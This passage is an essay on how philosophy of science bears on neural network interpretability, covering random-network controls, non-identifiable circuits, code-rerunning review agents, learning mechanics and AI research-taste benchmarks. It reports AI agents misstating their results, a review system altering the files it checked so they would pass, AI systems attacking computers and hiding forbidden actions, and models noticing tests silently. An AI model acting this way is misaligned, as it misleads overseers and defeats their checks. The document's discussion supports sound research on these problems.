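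Mayo's account explains why strategies like these should work, which a list of them does not. She holds that people have good evidence for a claim only after they have looked for ways it could be wrong and fairly well ruled them out. A test should therefore be likely to expose an error if there is one. Calibration with sound pulses meets this standard, since a poor detector would miss the pulses, as Weber's equipment did. The agreement between the air pumps does not meet it, since the water would probably have stayed up in any pump of the time, whether or not it stays up in a vacuum.

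Mayo's demand is hard to meet in many sciences because researchers cannot create a case where the claim is false and check whether the test detects this. Researchers who study neural networks can do so by building a network that has learned nothing and applying the same method to it.

### A dead salmon and untrained networks

In 2009 Craig Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and asked it to judge their emotions. In the usual analysis, the signal in small parts of the salmon's brain appeared to depend on the photographs. The researchers had separately tested each of the thousands of small volumes in a scan, so some were likely to match by chance, as when physicists searched many masses for an excess of photon pairs. Correcting for the number of tests removes such false matches.

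Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that research on neural networks has similar problems and that some of them are harder to fix. They collected earlier studies in which researchers applied a method to networks with random weights and got plausible explanations anyway:

| Method | What it found in networks with random weights |
|---|---|
| Attribution, which highlights the parts of an input that affected the output | Maps that still looked sensible |
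| Probes | Properties that the probes read with high accuracy |
| Sparse autoencoders | Features that appeared to have a clear meaning |
| Causal analyses | In small networks, many incompatible explanations; in other work, apparent matches with an algorithm that nobody had trained the network to carry out |

These results are less mysterious than they sound. An attribution map that mostly traces the outlines in a photograph will look sensible whatever the network does, because the outlines really are in the photograph. A network with random weights also scrambles its input without losing all the information in it. Suppose that someone chose the hidden weights of a small network at random and got

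r1 = max(0, 0.7 × x1 − 0.5 × x2)

r2 = max(0, 0.8 × x2 − 0.4 × x1)

| x1 | x2 | r1 | r2 | r1 + r2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

A probe that outputs yes when r1 + r2 is above 0.65 gets exclusive-or right in all four cases, even though the network is untrained. The same kind of probe could not do this from x1 and x2 directly, because a single unit cannot compute exclusive-or. The random layer happens to make the property easier to read. Some random weights would not work, but a layer with hundreds of random units almost always contains a combination that does.

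The comparison with the salmon is therefore not exact. The salmon's brain did not respond to the photographs, whereas a random network does respond to its input. A feature that a sparse autoencoder finds in a random network may correspond to something real in the text, but researchers cannot conclude that the network learned it.

### Comparing a trained network with random ones

Suppose a probe reads a yes-or-no property from a trained network with 90 per cent accuracy, and scores 84 per cent on the same network with random weights. If half the answers are yes, guessing would score 50 per cent. The probe beats guessing by 40 points, but 34 of those points appear without any training of the network, so at most 6 are evidence of anything the network learned. Reporting only the 90 per cent would be very misleading. In Mayo's terms, scoring above 80 per cent is a test that even an untrained network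 would pass.

One random network is not enough, because another set of random weights might score higher. Méloux and colleagues propose applying the method to many random versions of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of random versions that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of random versions)

If none of 20 random versions reaches 90 per cent, p is 1/21, or about 0.048, which is just below the usual threshold of 0.05. If two of them reach it, p is 3/21, or about 0.14, and the trained network's score is not good evidence of learning. A small p does not mean the difference is large. With enough random versions, a difference of 6 points or even 1 point could be statistically clear.

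They tried this on BERT, a language network from 2018, using probes that judged whether film reviews were positive or negative. The probes did much better than guessing in every layer, but they did not do reliably better in any layer than on 20 random versions of BERT. Probes that identified parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, did do reliably better on BERT's middle layers than on the random versions, but by a much smaller margin than they had over guessing.

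A third experiment concerned geography. Other researchers had found that probes could read the locations of places from the activations of language networks, and some people took this as a sign that the networks contain a kind of map. Méloux and colleagues used Pythia-160m, a small language network with 160 million weights. Before its first layer, a language network replaces each token with an embedding, a fixed list of numbers learned in training. A probe given only the embeddings of place names accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation in latitude and longitude. When the researchers kept the embeddings but randomised all the later layers, the figure fell to about 38 per cent by the last layer. The fully trained network did slightly better than the embeddings, and the results from its final layers were far outside the range of the 100 random versions. The later layers therefore add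 some information about location, but the embeddings already contain most of what the probe can read.

This experiment asked a narrower question than the one with BERT, because it randomised only part of the network. Other changes answer other questions:

| What the researcher changes | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|
| All the weights | Whether the result depends on training |
| The weights of some layers | Whether those layers contribute to it |
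| The directions of the activations, by a random rotation that mixes the units | Whether the result depends on individual units |
| The labels the probe learns from | Whether the probe could get this score by chance |
| The amount of training | When the result appears |

Most of these comparisons are cheap, even for a large network, since nobody has to train it again.

A random network can be too demanding a comparison. The word "dreadful" is enough to identify many bad reviews, and a random network preserves much of the information about which words it received. A trained network might represent the reviewer's opinion more usefully, yet a simple probe might score no higher on it. BERT may therefore represent opinion despite these results, which show only that this kind of probe is a poor way to find out on these reviews.

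Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their proposal because its purpose is to suggest hypotheses, not to test them. They are right that an explorer does not need a p-value for every observation, but the exemption should not extend to controls. Without the enzyme test of his dye, Brachet might have spent years describing an artefact of the staining. Running a method on one random network takes little time and can provide a similar check.

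### When several circuits fit

Random networks expose only some mistakes. Méloux and colleagues distinguish four ways in which an explanation of a network can fail, and exclusive-or provides simple examples of two of them:

- **Estimation error.** The result would change with another sample of inputs or another random start.
- **Misspecification.** Even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. If a researcher allows only rules that add a fixed amount for each input, the best rule for exclusive-or gives 0.5 every time.
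- **A mismatch between measurement and claim.** A probe can read from h1 that both inputs are on, but the network uses h2 to make the correction.
- **Non-identifiability.** Several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well.

Ordinary statistics can address estimation error, and comparisons with random networks reveal many mismatches. Non-identifiability is harder to address because all the competing explanations may pass these tests.

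A very small network shows how this happens. It has one input, X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal units, A and B, which each copy X. The output is 1 if A or B is 1. Researchers often test a proposed circuit by setting everything outside it to 0 and checking that the output stays the same. The last two columns below cover a further test, in which the researcher sets one unit to 1 while X is 0. A proposed circuit implies that changing a unit outside it will not affect the output.

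| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The real network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Circuit with both | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with neither | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Three circuits do equally well on the usual test, so two research groups could each publish a correct experiment, one reporting that the network uses A and the other that it uses B. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help, because these two circuits are equally simple. That preference also rules out the circuit with both units, the only one that passes every test in the table.

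Ayonrinde and Jaburi could draw some support from this example for their view that each network has a unique ideal explanation. There was a single best answer, but the usual test was too weak to identify it. Méloux and colleagues accept that someone may believe in one true algorithm, but point out that such a person needs evidence that singles it out. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would provide that evidence, and a second pathway may become active only for certain inputs. When Wang's group removed the main heads that copied "Mary", other heads that had contributed little until then took over the copying.

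They recommend stating the task before looking for an explanation. A researcher should specify which questions about the network the explanation has to answer (including questions about interventions), what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure how wrong an answer is. The error of an explanation is its average error over these questions. If several explanations share the lowest error, the researcher should report all of them. In the example, a correct report of the first test is "A alone is enough, and so is B", not "the network uses A".

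Méloux and colleagues admit that this does not stop anyone from choosing questions that favour their preferred explanation, but at least readers can see the choice. They also ask for some measure of uncertainty, since circuits can change with small decisions about the experiment. For example, three ways of removing a part, four measures of the effect and five sets of inputs give 60 possible analyses, and a paper may report only one.

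In *Empirical Precision and Theoretical Depth Across the Sciences*, Spescha (2026) thinks that such choices are a large part of why results vary more in the social sciences than in physics. Physicists can often test their assumptions one at a time, because many of these assumptions concern equipment that they can separate and adjust. Someone who analyses a dataset on a computer faces many choices that seem equally good. Computer-based research on networks also involves plenty of these choices, but a network is more like laboratory equipment than a finished dataset, because researchers can change one part of it and run it again.

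### Rerunning the code

Readers cannot see most of these decisions in the paper, but they can often find them in the code. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) propose that reviewers judge research on networks by running its code as well as reading the paper. They built a system of AI agents with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The system works through a checklist to assess whether the conclusions agree with the evidence, whether the results can be reproduced, and whether the findings carry over to new inputs or another network.

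They tested the system on 30 research projects, 10 by people and 20 by AI agents. More than 90 per cent failed at least one item on reproducibility, and 80 per cent failed at least one on consistency or keeping to the stated goal. These figures make the problems sound worse than they were, because a missing software package or needlessly repeated code could count as a failure. The system also checked each project three times, and an item passed only if it passed every time. Most of the projects were by AI agents, so the figures are weak evidence of how often people's published papers fail.

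One AI agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between the outputs of its circuit and those of the network. The rerun gave 0.72, because the agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so. In a project on the task with Mary and John, another agent wrote that its results strongly supported the hypothesis, although its circuit had retained −4.2 per cent of the network's performance. A third agent claimed to have found the circuit a network uses to handle unanswerable questions. Removing this circuit had only 0.73 times the effect of removing randomly chosen parts, which is evidence against the claim. The project's human reviewer had noted only that the justification was insufficient.

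Human reviewers found 87 failures. The system found 67 of these and 51 others that the reviewers had missed. It agreed with the reviewers on more than 80 per cent of the checks, but a version that could not run the code agreed on about 45 per cent. People took an average of 2.2 hours per project, while the system took less than half an hour for most of the AI agents' projects and about an hour for the human ones.

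The count of 51 extra failures raises Collins's regress again. Bai and colleagues use agreement with people as evidence that the system is good, then count some of its disagreements with people as discoveries. The human reviewers also rated the system's judgements, giving them more than 4.7 out of 5 on average, which partly answers the problem. But these reviewers were three of the researchers, and only one of them looked at each project. In early trials, the system sometimes changed the files it was checking to make them pass, so the researchers restricted its access to them. A better calibration would be to plant known errors in sound projects and count how many the system finds.

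Rerunning code exposes missing data, mistakes and selective reporting, but it reproduces any artefact of the method. Anyone who repeated the original analysis of the salmon's scans would find the same active regions in its brain. The checks on new inputs and other networks go further, but an attribution method that traces outlines would pass them too, because it does so in every photograph and for every network.

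### Franklin's strategies applied to networks

Researchers who study networks can use nearly all of Franklin's strategies, and some are much easier than in physics:

| Strategy | Is it available for networks? | An example of its use |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | Yes, on networks where someone has planted a behaviour or set the weights by hand | Using neurons to find planted backdoors |
| Reproducing known artefacts | Yes, since a probe should find in a random network whatever the words alone reveal | Some studies of probes since 2018 |
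| Excluding alternatives | Yes | Changing the architecture to find out whether induction heads cause the improvement in prediction |
| Using the result itself | Sometimes | The clock-face network, which did better with only five frequencies |
| A well-supported theory of the effect | Seldom | Neural collapse |
| A well-supported theory of the instrument | For recording activations, but not for sparse autoencoders | Reading activations directly from memory |
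| Statistics | Yes, at little cost | Uneven: missing significance tests were the most common failure of consistency that Bai and colleagues found |
| Intervention | Yes, and very exactly | Replacing activations with points on a helix |
| Independent confirmation | Yes, if the methods can go wrong in different ways | The several kinds of evidence for induction heads |
| Blind analysis | Yes | The closest case is the predictions that Shi's group registered before testing them |

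Researchers rely most on intervention, but it is less safe in neural networks than in microscopy. A biologist who injects fluid into a cell can see where it goes. Someone who replaces part of a network's activations may switch on a different pathway that normally does nothing, and the output will still change as they predicted. Méloux and colleagues list this among the known illusions. Random networks are a useful control here too, as is an intervention of the same size in a random direction.

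Calibration has the limitation that Collins pointed out for sound pulses. A planted backdoor may be simpler, or easier to separate from the rest of the network, than an ability that developed during months of training on ordinary text. Failure to find planted behaviours is a good reason to distrust a method, but success doesn't show that the method will also work in the cases researchers care about. Researchers can make the test more like those cases by planting behaviours in several different ways, including some that spread the behaviour across many layers.

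Independent confirmation needs the most care, because methods with different names can share an assumption. Two sparse autoencoders with lists of different lengths both assume that few features are active at once. A probe and a steering experiment may both assume that a property corresponds to a single direction in the activations. If the shared assumption is false, both methods can go wrong in the same way. The Dutch and English air pumps similarly shared a weakness despite being separate instruments, unlike the electron and fluorescence microscopes.

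Researchers can test whether methods agree because of shared assumptions by measuring how well they agree on a network with random weights. Suppose that two methods each pick the 10 most important of 100 units. If they chose at random, they would have one unit in common on average. Suppose they have 7 in common on the trained network. If they also have 6 in common on the random one, most of their agreement does not depend on anything the network has learned. If they have only 1 in common on the random one, shared assumptions are a much less likely explanation.

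Some evidence is more independent because it comes from a different kind of experiment. For example, researchers who studied induction heads read weights and removed heads, but they also trained new networks with a changed architecture, and the one-layer networks improved abruptly during training. A mistake in reading the weights might have misled the researchers about which heads to remove, but it would not have caused this improvement.

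## Is a theory from first principles still needed?

Well-controlled experiments can establish a fact about a network without a general theory of how networks learn. But in April 2026, Simon and colleagues, a group of 14 theorists, argued that such a theory is coming. They call it *learning mechanics*, and they want to derive it mathematically from the equations of training. The name comes from physics, where mechanics is the study of how forces move objects. Training moves a network through the space of possible weights, and the slope of the loss acts as the force.

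### What learning mechanics would derive

Every training run is a derivation in Hempel's sense, because the computer deduces the final weights from the starting weights, the data and the update rule. Simon and colleagues compare a theory of every detail to a map as large as the world. Learning mechanics would instead derive a few totals and averages, such as the loss, by an argument short enough for a person to follow.

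They list seven aims for the theory. One is that it should be fundamental, so that any assumption made along the way eventually follows from the equations of training. Another is that it should be intuitive, which is close to what de Regt means by intelligible. A third is that it should be humble, meaning explicit about where it stops applying.

This last aim is a good reason to want a derivation. Unlike a measured law, a derived one comes with a list of assumptions, so people can work out where it should fail. Simon and colleagues also think people will understand the circuits inside a trained network best if they know how training formed them, just as organs make more sense in light of evolution. And they hope to replace the trial and error that engineers still use to find most of their training methods. Thermodynamics was developed after steam engines were already in use, but it went on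 to explain much more than engines.

Nobody can calculate a large language network's loss by hand from its equations, so theorists combine two approaches. They solve simple cases, such as deep linear networks, to learn what to look for in large ones, and they measure regularities, such as scaling laws, to find out what needs explaining. Learning mechanics therefore conflicts less with the model-building view than it first appears to. Its exact results are true of the objects in its models, as Cartwright said of physics.

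### Learning rates and width

The best example of a useful derivation concerns the learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step. Engineers usually choose it by trying several values, which takes a lot of computation for a large network. The best value also depends on the network's width, the number of units in a layer.

A single output is enough to explain why. Suppose that the output is the sum of n activations, each multiplied by its own weight, and that every activation is 1. If the output is too high by an error e, and the loss is ½e², the slope of the loss is e for every weight. A step with learning rate η lowers each weight by ηe, and so lowers the output by nηe:

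new error = (1 − nη) × e

An engineer who found that 0.005 works well for a width of 100 would get these results in wider networks, starting from an error of 1:

| Width n | Error after one step, learning rate 0.005 | Error after one step, learning rate 0.5/n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 200 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 400 | −1 | 0.5 |
| 800 | −3 | 0.5 |

At a width of 400 the error never shrinks, and at 800 it triples with every step. Dividing the learning rate by the width removes the problem. Theorists write such rules in the form

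η = η0 × n^c

where the exponent c comes from the theory (here it is −1) and η0 comes from trials on a small network (here 0.5).

A real network has several layers and needs an exponent for each, as well as rules for the size of its starting weights. Theorists look for these by studying an infinitely wide network, which simplifies the mathematics, much as physicists derive the gas law for an infinite number of particles. But there are two infinite-width limits, and the one theorists studied first describes real networks poorly.

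The difference shows up in a network with one input, fixed at 1, and n hidden units with no max(0, z) step. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by a weight w and then by a second weight a, and the network adds up the results and divides by a number s. Each weight starts at 1 or −1 at random, so the sum before division is typically about √n in size. Setting s = √n therefore gives a starting output about 1 in size, while s = n gives one close to zero when n is large.

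Suppose that the output must rise by 1 in a single step of gradient descent. The step adds a multiple k of w to each a, and the same multiple of a to each w. This raises the output by 2kn/s, apart from a small extra term, so k must be s/(2n):

| Width n | Change in each weight, s = √n | Change in each weight, s = n |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0005 | 0.5 |

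With s = √n, the weights of a very wide network hardly move, although together they change the output as much as needed. Theorists call this *lazy* training and can solve it almost completely, but the hidden activations stay as they were at the start, so the network never learns new features. The solution also tends to overestimate how many examples a real network needs. With s = n, each weight moves substantially however wide the network is, and the hidden activations adapt to the data. Theorists call this *rich* training.

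Networks of ordinary size behave similarly. In an experiment by Chizat and colleagues, which Simon and colleagues repeated, a network with 200 hidden units learned to imitate one with three. When the researchers scaled the larger network's output down, its hidden units' weights grew and gathered around the directions of the smaller network's three units. When they scaled the output up, the weights barely moved, though the loss still fell.

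In 2021 Greg Yang and Edward Hu worked out which exponents lead to rich training in networks of any depth. They found that with any choice of exponents, training blows up, does nothing, or approaches one of these two limits. In 2022 Yang and other colleagues trained transformers of several widths on text. With the usual settings, the best learning rate fell as the networks became wider. With the exponents for rich training, it stayed almost the same, so an engineer could find it on a narrow network and use it for a wide one.

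Tuning the learning rate on a narrow network can save a lot of computation. A layer that connects n units to n others has n² weights, so a network a tenth as wide has about a hundredth as many weights in such layers. Trying 20 learning rates on the narrow network then takes about a fifth as much computation as training the wide one once on the same text.

### What the derivation leaves out

In this case the theory came before the practice, whereas experimenters found scaling laws and the edge of stability before anyone could derive them. But the theory gives only the exponents, and researchers still find η0 by trial and error. Simon and colleagues compare such results to the Reynolds number, which engineers calculate from a fluid's speed, density and viscosity and the width of a pipe. Engineers can use this number to predict whether the flow will be turbulent, even though they cannot work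 out the turbulent flow itself.

Simon and colleagues also admit that the theory "does not fully account for its empirical effectiveness". It describes what happens as the width goes to infinity, while engineers use widths far smaller than the number of training examples. Learning-rate transfer is useful only if the best learning rate gets close to its limit quickly as the width grows, and the limit alone doesn't determine how quickly that happens. For the same limit, the best learning rate at width n could be off by a fraction 1/n or 1/√n, which at a width of 100 is 1 per cent or 10 per cent.

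Physicists can calculate the error in the ideal pendulum's period, and several groups have begun to look for a similar calculation for neural networks. These groups have evidence that a few summary statistics converge quickly as networks get wider and roughly determine the best settings, but this is partly an experimental finding that needs explaining too.

Many theorists go further and believe that practical networks in general are rough approximations to infinite ones, as a weather forecast calculated on a grid approximates continuous air. Simon and colleagues call this the *Discretization Hypothesis*, and say that nobody has yet made it precise or proved it. They say that finding a general benefit of finite size that can't be obtained any other way would refute it.

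### Objections to the project

One objection is that capable people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. Simon and colleagues reply that large, successful networks are recent, that researchers can now measure them easily, that many more people are working on the problem, and that most major sciences took decades to develop. These are good reasons not to read much into past failure, but they give little reason to expect success. The worked examples are better evidence, though scaling laws still lack an agreed theory.

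A second objection is that theorists understand only objects far simpler than a language network. Simon and colleagues accept that working up to language networks will take a long time, but say that theories of small parts are already useful. Besides learning-rate transfer, they mention the rule that the learning rate should double when the number of examples in each step doubles. Theorists have explained this rule for plain gradient descent. They have also argued that, for methods that adjust the step size separately for each weight, the learning rate should grow only with the square root of the number of examples. With four times as many examples per step, the learning rate should then double instead of quadrupling.

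These successes are real, but they support a weaker claim than the one in the title of the 2026 paper *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*. A collection of local theories, each good for one setting, could keep growing without ever becoming a single theory, which would not surprise Cartwright. The case for a unified theory depends more on regularities found in very different networks, which suggest that many details of a network don't matter.

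The third objection is that people care about what a network does, such as whether it lies, and that equations for weights are at the wrong level to explain this. Simon and colleagues reply that the study of networks needs counterparts to physics (learning mechanics), biology (mechanistic interpretability) and psychology (research on a network's goals and personality). They accept that learning mechanics alone will be too low-level to answer questions about meaning.

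That concession seems right and important. Nobody can write down an equation that tells pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, which is why people train networks to do it. A theory of learning must therefore take some description of the data as given. Simon and colleagues agree that a theory of data is also necessary and count it as part of their project, which makes the project much larger.

Their most promising suggestion is that theorists could check the assumptions of interpretability researchers. Many of these researchers assume, for instance, that a feature corresponds to one direction in the activations and that a circuit occupies only a small part of the network. A derivation could give the conditions under which training produces features and circuits like these, which would be useful even to researchers with no interest in learning rates.

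### Full accounts and practical tools

People who look inside trained networks disagree in a similar way. Simon and colleagues describe an *ambitious* camp that wants a full explanatory theory and a *pragmatic* camp that mostly wants to intervene in particular cases.

Disappointing results with sparse autoencoders strengthened the pragmatic camp. In March 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that autoencoder features were worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' requests, and the team gave autoencoders a lower priority. That December, Smith, Nanda and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that the team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems that bear directly on making advanced AI safe. Nanda explained the change the next day in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. His first example of useful work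 was Anthropic's research on whether Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell it was being tested.

Another researcher, Lee Sharkey, drew a different conclusion from the same disappointment. According to elsiejang1, in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, he argued in June 2025 that researchers had been dividing up the wrong thing, the network's activations. He and his colleagues proposed splitting its weights instead, into components that each carry out one mechanism. Removing a component should not change the network's output on inputs for which it isn't needed, as with the weights of h2 in the first exclusive-or network. The components must also add up to the actual weights, which limits how finely anyone can divide them. At the time, the method did not yet work on large networks.

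Commercial interest in a fuller account also remains. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or working with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's research on neurons.

Anthropic's interpretability team nevertheless turned during 2026 towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason Lindsey gave in December is that Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators needed to know why. Another is that people may soon learn less by reading what a network writes while it works on a problem. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude networks at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written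 reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

Lindsey also reports that fully explaining a network's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into words has gone better. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to translate them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a network to describe an activation in words, and another to reconstruct the activation from the description. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes registered that it was being tested without saying so, and the researchers confirmed this by other methods.

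The confirmation was needed because the training rewards accurate reconstruction, not true descriptions. The two copies could in principle settle on wording that works as a code between them but misleads human readers. The descriptions became more informative during training, but nobody has a theory of when to believe them. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind to monitor its networks, though Lindsey cautions that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

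### Whether understanding must be human

AI systems now do some of this research, although both camps usually assume that the people doing it will be the ones who understand the networks. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI systems choose experiments. On eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training text, one system proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second system wrote and ran the code, which separated judgement from programming skill.

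Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked under the same conditions, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. If that attempt took 20 hours of computing to reach a score that the AI reached in 10, the AI was twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient on average (95 per cent confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of its attempts cost about $280, compared with about $9,100 for an expert's.

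The AI systems were not better at everything. The strongest experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 seldom repeated an experiment to check the result. The tasks came with a clear score to improve, and Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether the systems could choose a problem worth solving. None of the 540 AI submissions they classified contained a component new to the literature, but neither did any of the experts' submissions.

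In other studies, AI systems did worse at choosing what to work on. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked them which of two proposals for safety research was better. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for other researchers. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems the literature up to 2025 and compared their proposals with what scientists published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions but fell far behind on concrete approaches. However, both tests take human judgement as the standard, so a good idea that people had missed would also score poorly.

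A search for a better score can be efficient even if nobody knows why the winning method works. Predicting the result of an experiment before running it is closer to understanding, and Jaffe and Sherburn tested this too, on 1,173 experiments. The best systems closed about half the gap in accuracy between predicting that the previous score would repeat and making the best predictions that random variation would allow. De Regt's test, recognising a theory's consequences without exact calculation, does not obviously exclude a machine. But he also requires an explanation, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not ask the systems to give.

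Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, notes that AI systems have become much better at predicting DNA and protein sequences, but that people often cannot understand the patterns involved and gain no biological insight from them. Without a theory from first principles, an AI might likewise learn to predict how networks train while people remain unable to understand its predictions.

Simon and colleagues consider the objection that AI will understand itself before people do. They reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people who oversee AI need a theory they can follow. The second reply is a forecast, and the result with Opus 5.5 is some evidence against it. The third is stronger because it holds even if an AI discovers the theory and teaches it to people. An AI's understanding may be enough to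 build a better network, but people need at least some understanding of their own to check what an AI does.

### Where the two sides disagree

The two sides have more in common than one would think from their slogans. Simon and colleagues advise newcomers to experiment often and to prefer simple insights to difficult theorems. Anthropic's team still does basic research on how networks think and generalise. Neither side expects anyone to derive a network's answer to a particular question from the equations of training in a way people could follow.

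They disagree partly about time. Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect theorists to solve within about a decade. Someone who has to decide this month whether to release a network would reasonably choose a monitor that works most of the time over a theory that may come later.

They also disagree about how far people can rely on a tool without knowing why it works. A monitor that passed its tests on one network may fail on the next one developers release. Pragmatic researchers can retest it each time, which works if the tests include the situations that matter. With a theory that covers networks of that kind, they could predict a failure they had not thought to test for.

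A theory is most needed for training. Lindsey writes that training meant to make Claude behave well "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape its character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Reading activations can help detect such failures after training, but predicting them beforehand would require at least a reliable rule for how the effects of training spread to new situations, which learning mechanics does not yet provide.
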